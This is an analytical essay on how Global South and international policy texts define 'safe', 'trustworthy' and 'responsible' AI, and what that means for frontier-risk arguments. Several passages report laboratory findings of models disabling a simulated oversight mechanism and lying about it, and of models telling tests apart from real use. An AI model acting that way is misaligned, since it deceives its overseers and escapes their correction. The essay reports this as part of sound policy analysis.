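# What "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI mean in Global South policy, and what this does to arguments about frontier risk

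## What frontier-safety arguments claim and what the policy words usually mean

Since 2023, governments and regional bodies across the Global South (Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, which some authors call the "Global Majority") have written strategies, declarations and guides on artificial intelligence. Latin American and Caribbean ministers issued the Santiago Declaration in 2023. In 2024, the African Union issued its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a guide for organisations that build or use AI. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, maps these texts and many others. The texts repeatedly use the words "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible". Researchers who study the most capable AI models also talk about "safe AI", but they often mean something else by it.

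A data-protection official who reads that phrase in a national strategy will think of a system that handles personal records lawfully, does not leak them, and leaves people someone to complain to. A tester who examines new models for dangerous capabilities will want to know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and whether it behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does under test. A system can meet one reader's standard but not the other's. A chatbot that stores no personal data might still help with the weapon, while a clinic's files can be leaked by a model far too weak to help anyone make one.

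### The frontier-safety argument

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task. The models that count as frontier change as newer ones overtake older ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard account of the risks. Governments initiated the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that nominated members of the advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but did not endorse any policy. The 2026 edition sorts risks into three classes.

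| Class | How the harm arises | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to do harm | Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | The AI does not work as its developer or user intended | Unreliable output; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Wide deployment changes how people and institutions work | Labour-market disruption; loss of human autonomy |

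"Systemic risk" is easy to misread when comparing policies across jurisdictions. In the European Union's AI Act, the term refers to risks from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which is a different idea from the one in the third row of the table.

The table omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2025 edition covered all four, but the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left the broader concerns to other bodies, such as a new United Nations scientific panel. The scope of "AI safety" therefore changed between two editions of one publication, thirteen months apart. India's electronics and IT minister tied safety to inclusion in a foreword to the narrower edition.

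Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, that may be impossible to reverse. Such risks fall in more than one row of the table. An epidemic that someone starts with AI's help belongs in the first row, and loss of control belongs in the second. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot easily regain it. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions that would have to hold at the same time for this to happen.

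The AI would need capabilities such as hiding its behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to stop it. It would also need a propensity to use them against people's intentions, either because someone instructs it to or because training has given it the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Finally, people would have to deploy the AI where it had the opportunity to use these capabilities. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

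The evidence for the first two conditions comes mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems could not bring about loss of control. They also reported that the length of task an agent could complete on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such a conclusion goes out of date quickly. Experts disagree widely about where this leads. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

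A frontier-safety argument draws a conclusion about duties from these possibilities. The capabilities or behaviour of frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. If the harm is irreversible, it will be too late to write the rule after the first accident. Evidence arrives more slowly than new models do. Therefore somebody must have duties before the harm occurs, and the obvious candidate is the developer, who trains the model, rather than the deployer, who uses it in a product or service.

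The step about evidence is the weakest, because a government that waits for proof may leave people exposed, while one that acts early may lock in measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They make no policy recommendations, so the conclusion about duties is the advocates' own. The obvious duty to impose is a test before release, but such tests have become harder to trust as models have got better at distinguishing tests from real use. AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI systems and advise governments on their risks, do much of this testing. Some of them now have "security" in their names instead of "safety".

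### The four ordinary meanings

In most policy writing, "safe AI" refers to more everyday concerns than it does in frontier-safety arguments. The simplest is reliability, which means that the system does its job where people use it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's risk framework, borrows an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions.

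Those conditions matter a great deal in medicine. Software can check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can end in blindness. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, describes an algorithm with a validated sensitivity of 87%, meaning it caught 87 of every 100 people with the disease. In public health settings in northern India, sensitivity was between 60% and 80%, and specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared, was as low as 14%. Mirugwe attributes part of the gap to the cameras used in routine screening, which photograph the eye without widening the pupil and produce poorer images.

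For the underlying trial, reported in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Duggal and colleagues invited five companies to submit algorithms. Four of the five were Indian, so foreign software used on local patients is too simple an explanation. Such tools can also work well in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a check of another algorithm on 4,537 patients sampled at random from more than 600,000. The algorithm caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the rest. A tool's reliability depends on the setting where it is used, including the camera and the person operating it.

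Data protection covers whether anyone had a lawful ground to collect information about people, who can see it, and whether those people can have it corrected. A hospital might train a model on patient records and later find that users can extract a patient's details from it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) includes this kind of extraction in its survey of the harms that AI researchers study.

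Credit scoring illustrates the last two meanings, non-discrimination and consumer protection. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) uses the example of a credit-scoring model that is more accurate for some groups of applicants than for others. This is a problem of non-discrimination, which requires that a system not treat people worse because of the group they belong to. If the model causes the bank to refuse or overcharge an applicant who deserves a loan, that is a matter of consumer protection, whatever group the applicant belongs to. Consumer protection guards customers against faulty, misleading or unfair products and gives them a route to redress.

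All four kinds of harm usually affect identifiable people, often one at a time, and the deployer usually provides the remedy afterwards. The retinopathy software is dangerous because it works badly, so a better model would be safer. In frontier-safety arguments, by contrast, the danger grows with what the model can do. An official who has learned to equate "safe" with "works well" could reasonably assume that a more capable model is safer.

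Two policy labels combine these meanings. "Trustworthy AI" is AI that meets a list of requirements, usually including robustness, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability. "Responsible AI" means that the people who build and use the systems act with care, accountability and respect for rights.

Sengupta finds that many civil society groups, Global South governments and digital-rights advocates emphasize immediate and observable harm, and compares this with an influential framing built on unlikely but extreme events. Some academic philosophers also defend the broad reading of "safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that there is no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. They propose that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count, including work on bias and privacy, and that researchers should weigh each project on its merits instead of reserving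 the word "safety" for catastrophes from future systems. Their definition still includes research on frontier risk.

### Safety, security and trustworthiness

Policy texts often conflate safety, security and trustworthiness. Safety is about harm that the system itself causes, while security is about harm that an attacker does to the system or through it. Calling a system trustworthy means judging that people are justified in relying on it.

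Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent and illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy channel. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the receiver recomputes to see whether noise has corrupted the message. This detects accidental errors, but an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

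A self-driving car can therefore be safe in normal traffic but insecure because someone can hack it, while a medical system can be secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased. A failure of one kind can also cause the other, as when a hijacked car crashes.

Researchers differ on whether misuse is a safety problem or a security problem. Lin and colleagues class deliberate misuse under security. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse, and they reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's code. If someone gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen, that is a security problem in the first usage and a safety problem in the second. A government that assigns "AI security" to its cybersecurity agency may or may not have made the agency responsible for such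 cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whoever is trusted. Many philosophers add that trust is more than reliance, since an alarm clock that fails disappoints its owner but does not betray her. On that view, "trustworthy AI" is a loose way of saying AI that people can sensibly rely on.

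Jacovi and Miller give a more exact definition, in which a model is trustworthy only with respect to a stated "contract" that it is capable of keeping. They call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by changing how good the model is and seeing whether people's trust changes too. If they trust it because the screen looks professional, their trust will not change.

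The contract matters most for policy. Accuracy, privacy and equal treatment can each be a contract. A model could satisfy every contract on a government's list, and be accurately certified as trustworthy under that list, even if nobody had asked what a terrorist could do with it or whether it would resist being switched off.

### Two rival claims and four questions

On one view, the ordinary usage of "safe AI" leaves frontier-safety arguments with no place in policy. In this outcome, which can be called absorption, a government writes the phrase into its strategy, attaches requirements on privacy, bias and consumer rights, and can then report that it has dealt with AI safety, even though none of those requirements covers safety in the frontier sense. On the rival view, the same usage gives frontier-safety arguments clauses to build on. A text that already demands risk assessment or human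 oversight may contain an opening, meaning a clause to which legislators could add a frontier-safety duty without changing the text's own terms. A dispute over who may define safety underlies both views.

Which view fits a given text depends on its clauses, and four questions help in reading them.

1. Does the text name harm that comes from a model's own capabilities or behaviour?
2. Does it allow action before anyone has observed the harm?
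3. Does it treat scale and irreversibility as grounds for stricter duties?
4. Does it place duties on the developer before release?

This list is this reference's own, based on the frontier-safety argument, and does not come from any treaty or standards body. A text can fail on all four counts and still be a good law on the matters it covers. The fourth question is there because some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and after that nobody can recall the model.

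The answers can be partial, as they are for medical software. India's 2025 draft guidance, as Mirugwe describes it, places AI imaging tools in a device class that requires clinical validation. The answer to the first question is perhaps half a yes, because the harm comes from the software's own behaviour, but from its errors rather than its capabilities. The answer to the second is yes, because the tools must be validated before use. The answer to the fourth is also yes where the manufacturer has to do this before sale. The answer to the third is no if the class reflects only what can happen to a patient, and not how many people one failure could affect or whether the harm could be undone.

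## How international texts made safety one item in a list of trustworthy qualities

The motive for defining "trustworthy AI" by a list of requirements is sensible. An auditor can find out how often a system makes mistakes and who has access to its records, but nobody can inspect it for trustworthiness in general.

Drafters usually start from a broad worry, for example that AI could cause irreversible harm to people on a large scale. They then look for things that someone could check in a single system, such as an error rate, a privacy assessment and a member of staff with authority to overrule the output, and give each its own heading. The list then replaces the worry, and an organisation that has gone through every heading can call its system trustworthy.

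Lists of trustworthy qualities tend to leave out anything that isn't a property of a single system. An auditor cannot inspect a model that nobody has built yet. Harm from thousands of interacting systems may not show up in any one of them. A ban on a particular use, such as governments scoring their citizens, concerns what people do with a system, and that system may still be accurate and well documented. Drafters can leave out frontier-safety arguments simply because they want every line to be checkable, even if they don't dislike the arguments.

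The European Union produced one of the most influential of these lists. Some drafters objected to such arguments, and participants left an unusually full record of the dispute.

### The European guidelines of 2019

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 and gave it nine months to write ethics guidelines. The group had 52 members, only four of them philosophers. In slides for the European Parliament, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz and a member of the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society.

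The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, listed ten requirements alphabetically, so safety came ninth, between robustness and transparency. The guidelines called the list non-exhaustive and warned that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes".

The final text, the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), came out in April after more than 500 public comments. Safety now shared one of its seven requirements with technical robustness. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) lists four parts of that requirement, only one of which names safety: resilience to attack, a fallback plan and "general safety", accuracy, and reliability.

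In that sub-item, the group wrote that the necessary safety measures depend on the size of the risk, which depends on the system's capabilities, and that developers who foresee particularly high risks should test their safety measures in advance. People concerned about frontier risk can cite this passage because it covers both capabilities and action before harm occurs, though it is voluntary.

The draft had gone much further, with a section on "potential longer-term concerns". The drafters conceded that all existing AI was limited to particular domains and that the scenarios they described might be very improbable. But because the harm could be very high, they argued that risk assessments should still consider these scenarios and that someone should fund work to reduce the uncertainty. Their examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and artificial general intelligence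 (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. A footnote explained that if an AGI builds its own more powerful successors, nothing guarantees that they will keep its goals, even if the designers implemented human values carefully at the start. The group had made a frontier-safety argument almost five years before the Bletchley Park summit, though in a working document that was not an official position of the Commission.

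The group marked the section "highly controversial" and asked the public for views. The public disagreed as well. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, reports that members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of the last meeting. Most accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they could not agree on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were among those risks.

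The best-known account of the outcome is *No red lines*, a news article by Klöver and Fanta that relies largely on interviews with Metzinger and with Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC. According to the article, the section on long-term risks disappeared except for a hint in a footnote after two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw.

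The cut in the guidelines themselves was less drastic. The main text still has a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, in which the group asks readers to keep "black swans" (very rare events with very large effects) in mind and calls for regular assessments. A footnote to that paragraph lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI as examples that some people consider long-term concerns and many others consider unrealistic.

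The final text no longer includes the explanation of how a self-improving system could depart from its designers' values, or the call to invest in reducing the uncertainty. Readers learn that experts disagree, but not what the danger would be. None of the seven requirements covers it, so a company could work through the whole list without encountering it.

### Who objected, and why

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that pass for human. Metzinger said industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Pachl gives the same account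 and chiefly blames the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

The term "red lines" was dropped early in the drafting. The law firm Freshfields noted that a leaked version had listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", whereas the draft published in December 2018 had "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger complained that nothing non-negotiable was left. According to Smuha's account, which partly answers him, the final guidelines describe some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development "should not proceed in that form". But each developer still decides when that condition applies, whereas a red line would not leave the decision to them.

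Klöver and Fanta blame industry in their headline, and two witnesses agree with them about the red lines. But this explanation fits the long-term section poorly. The two members they name as having threatened to leave over that section were both academics, and Smuha observes that divisions over AGI often did not follow the stakeholder groups. The group also included people who took such risks seriously. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, points out that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member. The mathematician Olle Häggström helped Metzinger with passages towards the end of the work, without success. The rules allowed any member to refuse to sign and to write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, including Metzinger.

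Klöver and Fanta say only that the section went too far for the objectors. Floridi defended the finished guidelines a month later in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* (Floridi, 2019), without mentioning long-term risk. But he had already called true AI "utterly implausible" in an earlier essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, and he later made the case at length in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022).

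Part of that case is that mere logical possibility gives nobody a reason to act. Floridi grants that superintelligence "could" develop, but only in the sense that a stranger "could" leave you ten million dollars. He adds that exponential growth often flattens out, so past progress in computing proves little about the future. He wrote that smart machines have zero intelligence, the same as an abacus, and he argues that anyone who wants to be taken seriously should point to something in computer science that makes the danger even remotely plausible.

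The comparison with the abacus is less convincing than it once was. Growth may still flatten, but the evidence Bengio and colleagues report about longer tasks and disabled oversight is the kind Floridi was asking for, and it weakens the claim that there is nothing to discuss.

Floridi's other argument is moral, and it matters more for the Global South. He calls the worry about superintelligence "a rich-world preoccupation" and "irresponsibly distracting", and contrasts it with the 2.2 billion people who lacked safely managed drinking water, according to a 2019 count by UNICEF and the World Health Organization. Improvements in AI models do not rebut this argument. A ministry with a small staff has to choose what to work on, and a clause about AGI uses up attention that could go to a faulty benefits system. The argument is weaker as a reason for removing a paragraph from guidelines that already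 ran to dozens of pages and also covered topics like environmental wellbeing. It also assumes that an AI disaster would spare poor countries, when an epidemic started with AI's help would probably do the most damage where hospitals are weakest.

Dignum's reasons are harder to establish. In a much later interview for the Carnegie Council, she argues that technology reflects decisions about what to build and who benefits, rather than simply happening to people. Someone with that view might well dislike a text about machines that escape their makers, since it draws attention away from the makers, but it is a guess that she reasoned this way in 2019. In a 2025 paper, AlgorithmWatch, which published Klöver and Fanta's article in English, took long-term risks from powerful systems seriously but objected to the outsized attention that "superintelligence" and AGI receive in governance debates.

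Floridi had predicted that the guidelines would inform legislation, and for most of the critical concerns he was right. The digital-rights group Access Now, in *Algorithmic accountability*, urged the Commission to set red lines after all. The EU AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring, restricts police use of face recognition and requires that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. A recital also recommends the guidelines' ethical principles as a basis for codes of conduct. It uses "long-term" too, but for effects on "the individual, society and democracy". Frontier risk came back into EU law separately, through duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which drew little on the list.

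### What "safe" means in the other lists

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich states, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, a month after the European guidelines. The texts resemble each other because the two efforts were connected. Smuha notes that several people sat on both expert groups, that the Commission belonged to the OECD's group, and that the OECD chose to use the same concept of "trustworthy AI".

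UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Engineers produced their own versions. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published a technical report on trustworthiness in AI (TR 24028) in 2020, and NIST, the US standards agency, issued its AI risk management framework in 2023. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, without a vote.

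| Text | What "safe" means in it | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | The system works properly and does "not pose unreasonable safety risk", even under foreseeable misuse | Shares one of five principles with robustness and security |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | People avoid and prevent "unwanted harms", as distinct from "vulnerabilities to attack" | Shares one of ten principles with security |
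| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) | "Freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | One example in an open list of characteristics |
| NIST framework (2023) | The system does not, under defined conditions, endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment" | One of seven characteristics |
| UN resolution 78/265 (2024) | No separate definition | One of three adjectives that share a single list of qualities |

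Taken literally, none of the first four definitions excludes catastrophic risk, so someone who wanted to regulate frontier models could base rules on any of them. Human extinction is an unwanted harm, and few people would call it tolerable. The OECD's mention of foreseeable misuse covers a novice who asks a model for help with a pathogen.

The meaning of safety narrows later, when an organisation has to show that it complies. Applying "unreasonable" and "not tolerable" requires a threshold, and thresholds are easiest to set for harms that have already happened often enough to count. NIST's "defined conditions" are harder to write down for a general-purpose model than for a factory machine, because users keep finding new uses for the model. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, so good behaviour under the defined conditions is weaker evidence of safety than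 it would be for a lift or a pacemaker.

Some of the texts say more about safety than their definitions suggest. Elsewhere in its framework, NIST advises that development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present, until people can manage them. UNESCO's member states agreed that a human should make the final decision when its effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse. Frontier-safety arguments also treat irreversibility as a reason for stricter rules, but UNESCO's rule applies to single decisions, such as whether to switch off a patient's ventilator, and not to the release of a model. When the OECD revised its principles in 2024, it added security risks to the sentence in the table, along with a clause on overriding systems that behave in undesired ways.

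The UN resolution goes furthest in defining these terms by list. Its sponsors, led by the United States, gave one list for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems: they are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented towards sustainable development, and responsible. "Reliable" is the closest of these to safety in the engineer's sense, and nothing on the list corresponds to security. A government that quotes the phrase has therefore agreed to a good deal about inclusion and development but very little about what a model might be capable of.

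The definition also covers only systems "in the non-military domain". States could hardly have agreed on a wider scope without a vote. As a result, autonomous weapons, which were on Metzinger's list of red lines, fall outside the most widely supported statement of what safe AI is. The resolution's operative part, however, encourages states to identify, test and mitigate risks before systems go into use, which gives advocates of frontier-safety duties more to build on than the definition does.

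### Two criticisms of the word "trustworthy"

Metzinger attacked the guidelines' central term in the week they came out. "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy", he wrote, in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Philosophers who think trust is more than reliance would agree. Metzinger also made the practical point that good, robust AI will help an unethical company or government behave unethically more effectively. Calling the AI trustworthy therefore leaves out the most important fact, which is who controls it. He concluded that the talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets.

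During its consultation, the expert group heard the objection that machines cannot deserve trust, and it added a paragraph in reply. As Smuha summarises it, "trustworthy AI" refers to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and technology around a system, including those who develop and use it. That answers the conceptual complaint fairly well, since people and organisations can deserve trust. It answers the practical complaint less well, because several of the seven requirements still describe properties of the system, and a dishonest ministry could meet many of them with a well-built surveillance tool.

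Those involved mostly agreed on the commercial aim. The draft announced that Europe would use ethics "to develop a unique brand of AI". Two years later, in an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), even Metzinger called the basic idea exactly right. He said that if people could not trust technology from the United States and China on ethical grounds, trustworthy technology might be Europe's selling point. He objected that the brand had too little substance, and he wanted binding rules.

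Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI Ethics*, makes the related complaint that guidelines have attached so many good qualities to "trustworthiness" that it risks becoming a buzzword that researchers cannot turn into a working concept. The best reply is in Floridi's defence of the guidelines. By 2019 more than 70 sets of AI principles were in circulation, and a company could choose whichever suited what it was already doing. One authoritative list makes that harder, even if it is overloaded and unoriginal. This is a fair point, but the benefit depends on what is on the list, because everyone who adopts it also adopts its omissions.

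Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU, in the law that followed, treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. They argue that this confuses an authority's judgement about risk with people's trust, which the authority cannot produce by decree. A regulator may find a risk acceptable while the people exposed to it have good reasons for distrust, or may reassure people into trusting a system more than it deserves.

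A regulator could answer that the law has to set some standard, and that product safety has long worked with tolerable risk. Lifts, for example, are certified without asking whether passengers trust them. This seems right for most of the AI systems that governments buy. It is harder to apply to dangers that have no record, because judging whether a risk is acceptable normally requires some idea of how likely the harm is. The expert group's draft defined a black swan as an event so rare that science cannot compute its probability. An official who has to classify such an event as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" has little evidence to use, and may find it simpler to leave the event out of the assessment.

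### How the list travelled south

UNESCO has the widest reach of these organisations, since almost every African, Asian and Latin American state is a member and took part in adopting the Recommendation. Governments can also use the results of its Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions and skills, to write a national strategy. A small ministry without its own AI specialists gains a lot from this help, and it naturally starts from UNESCO's headings. UNESCO also helped to organise the 2023 meeting in Chile that produced the Santiago Declaration.

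The OECD's principles reached the Global South mainly through Latin America. Of the 42 countries that first adopted them, 36 were OECD members, including Chile and Mexico. The other six, according to Smuha, were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. No African country was among the 42, though Egypt adopted the principles in 2021. In June 2019 the G20, which includes India, Indonesia and South Africa, expressed support for principles drawn from the OECD's, so within weeks they had the backing of governments that had no part in the drafting. Smuha warned at the time that the principles were rather abstract and that it remained to be seen how countries would carry them out. The abstraction made them easier to adopt for a government writing its first strategy, because it could keep the headings and list its existing laws under them.

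Technical standards spread with less public attention. A national standards body can adopt an ISO text unchanged, give it a national number and publish it as its own, as the Bureau of Indian Standards and Brazil's ABNT have done with international AI standards. A ministry can then write the standard's definitions into a tender without any debate in parliament. TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Under that definition, a hospital that expects its supplier to protect patient data will get a check on data protection, but it will get a check for dangerous capabilities only if somebody expects one and knows how to verify the result.

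## The African Union strategy: safety as protection from attackers and harmful content

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, prepared its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) quickly. A committee approved an outline in November 2023, the AU Commission held online consultations in April 2024, and the Executive Council adopted the final text in Accra that July. The strategy is not binding, but the AU wants its members to write national strategies in line with it, so its definitions can reappear in dozens of them.

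### A definition from cybersecurity

In Section 2.4.4.2, on "AI safety and security", the African Union requires AI systems developed and used in Africa to be safe and secure. This means that "non-authorised and maleficent actors cannot access them" and that no data breaches occur. Any security breach must be promptly noticed, fixed and isolated so that it leads to no further incidents.

This is a cybersecurity definition, covering access control, breach prevention and incident response. Later in the strategy, the AU calls for the ability to "identify, protect, detect, respond and recover", which are the five functions of NIST's original Cybersecurity Framework, in the same order.

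Under this definition, a well-guarded system is safe whatever it does for its authorized users. A chatbot that explained to a paying subscriber how to culture a pathogen would still count as safe, because nobody had broken in. The definition also omits most of the ordinary meanings of safety. The retinopathy software that did so badly in northern India would count as safe as long as its patient records did not leak. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, the AU has defined "secure" and applied the definition to "safe" as well.

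One frontier concern, the theft of model weights, fits the definition, because a developer that keeps intruders out also stops them from copying the weights. But the definition covers systems "developed and used within Africa", and the companies with frontier weights to protect are mostly on other continents.

The AU first defines safety as protecting AI systems from attackers, but in the next paragraph it treats safety as protecting people from what others do with AI. It lists misinformation, hate speech, gender-based violence carried out with technology, and illegal surveillance, and warns that they undermine democratic processes and increase violence. None of these harms requires breaking into an AI system. A party activist with an ordinary account can make a fake video of an opponent, and a police force that spies on journalists is usually an authorised user of its own software.

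The safety section also covers war. It names autonomous weapons and describes a less familiar danger, in which a complex AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side puts its forces on alert, and the other responds in kind, creating the threat the system predicted. This scenario could kill a great many people, and it is the only harm in the section that starts with the AI's own behaviour, apart from a remark about harmful stereotypes in generated content.

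Weapons are a present concern for the AU. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) examined 99 AU policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. According to those documents, warring parties in Libya routinely use autonomous weapons, and the armed group al-Shabaab has used drones to watch AU troops. The AU has called for a legally binding agreement on such weapons. Its idea of AI safety is therefore wider in this respect than the UN General Assembly's, which covers only non-military AI.

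### Four groups of risk and one mention of existential risk

The AU gives its general view of AI risk in an earlier section, 1.4.2, which sorts the main risks into four groups:

- **Environmental:** energy use, water for cooling data centres, and electronic waste.
- **System-level:** bias and discrimination, and breaches of privacy.
- **Structural:** wider gender gaps, lost jobs, unequal access to AI, and threats to intellectual property.
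- **Risks to African values:** damage to social cohesion, democracy, human rights and indigenous knowledge.

"System-level" risk in this list is unrelated to "systemic risk" in EU law. The four groups are a poor guide to what the AU later means by "safe". They omit weapons, barely cover attackers, and overlap with the safety section mainly on disinformation and unlawful surveillance.

Neither list includes loss of control, and the phrase does not appear in the strategy. "Frontier" appears only in two footnotes, one citing a McKinsey report on productivity and the other giving a British government web address. "Existential risks" appears once, in a recommendation that the AU Commission lead Africa's part in global debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The AU does not explain what those risks are. The recommendation is in the section on diplomacy, and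 the sections on risk and safety contain nothing that corresponds to them.

There is a case for putting them there, because no African government can inspect a laboratory in California, but the AU can demand to take part when the states that can do so negotiate. But a delegation with no research to draw on has little to contribute. The AU complains that Africa has a limited presence at such meetings, partly because travel is expensive and technical expertise is scarce.

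In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an AU body, called on states to maintain human control over AI and to make this a human rights principle. This resolution is the best starting point within the AU's own tradition for an argument about loss of control. The strategy mentions it in a background chapter but does not take it up in any of the fifteen action areas.

They give far more space to who owns and directs the technology, and warn that AI from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty. *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, credits the AU's "local first" principle with moving the "locus of control" over AI design and regulation to Africa. On this view, Africans have never had control of AI and so cannot lose it.

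### The British source

The footnote with the British government address shows that the safety section's list of threats comes from the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The annex is part of *Frontier AI*, a set of papers that officials published in October 2023 to inform the Bletchley Park summit and that did not represent government policy. The AU took its list of threats from papers about frontier AI but left out frontier AI itself.

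The borrowing is almost word for word. In both texts, physical risks arise as generative AI "becomes embedded in more physical systems, including critical infrastructure", and the AU adds military systems. The online version of the annex was updated in April 2025, so it may differ slightly from the version the AU used.

| Threat | In the British annex | In the AU strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation, images of child abuse; the most likely harms, with the highest impact | The same examples, plus gender-based violence and illegal surveillance; no rating |
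| Political | Synthetic media that weaken democracy and trust in government; growing more likely | The same, without the rating |
| Physical | AI inside infrastructure; likely to grow; military risks excluded | The same, with military systems added |
| Instructions for weapons | Help for violent groups with physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones | Absent |
| Terrorism | Help with propaganda, recruitment, funding, weapons and planning | Absent from the list |
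| Unforeseen threats | Almost certain to emerge, some because AI systems are unpredictable | Absent |

The three items that the AU kept all come from the summary at the top of the annex, and weapons and terrorists appear only further down. A drafter in a hurry may have just copied the summary.

The omission is still odd for the AU, whose police body and research centre on terrorism both contributed to the strategy. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, takes the rule against unauthorised access to be aimed at terrorists, among others, and criticises the AU for giving no detailed counterterrorism measures. Enwereazu adds that extremist groups in Africa already use AI for propaganda and video editing, though so far on a limited and experimental scale.

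The AU also passed over a better definition. The annex defines "safety and security" as "the protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population". Because this definition is about people rather than systems, it would have suited the AU's worries about democracy and violence far better than the AU's definition about data breaches, and it would also have covered an epidemic.

Part of the narrowing had already happened in the UK government paper that the AU cited. Annex B covers risks only up to 2025 and does not discuss loss of control. The main paper in the set, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, describes two ways that loss of control could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might actively try to increase their own influence. The paper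 reports that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others saw a real possibility of permanent and catastrophic loss. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) was also available, but the AU cited only Annex B.

British officials judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, but their forecast covered only 18 months. The AU removed the dates and ratings from their list of risks and used it as a general account of AI safety in a plan for 2025 to 2030.

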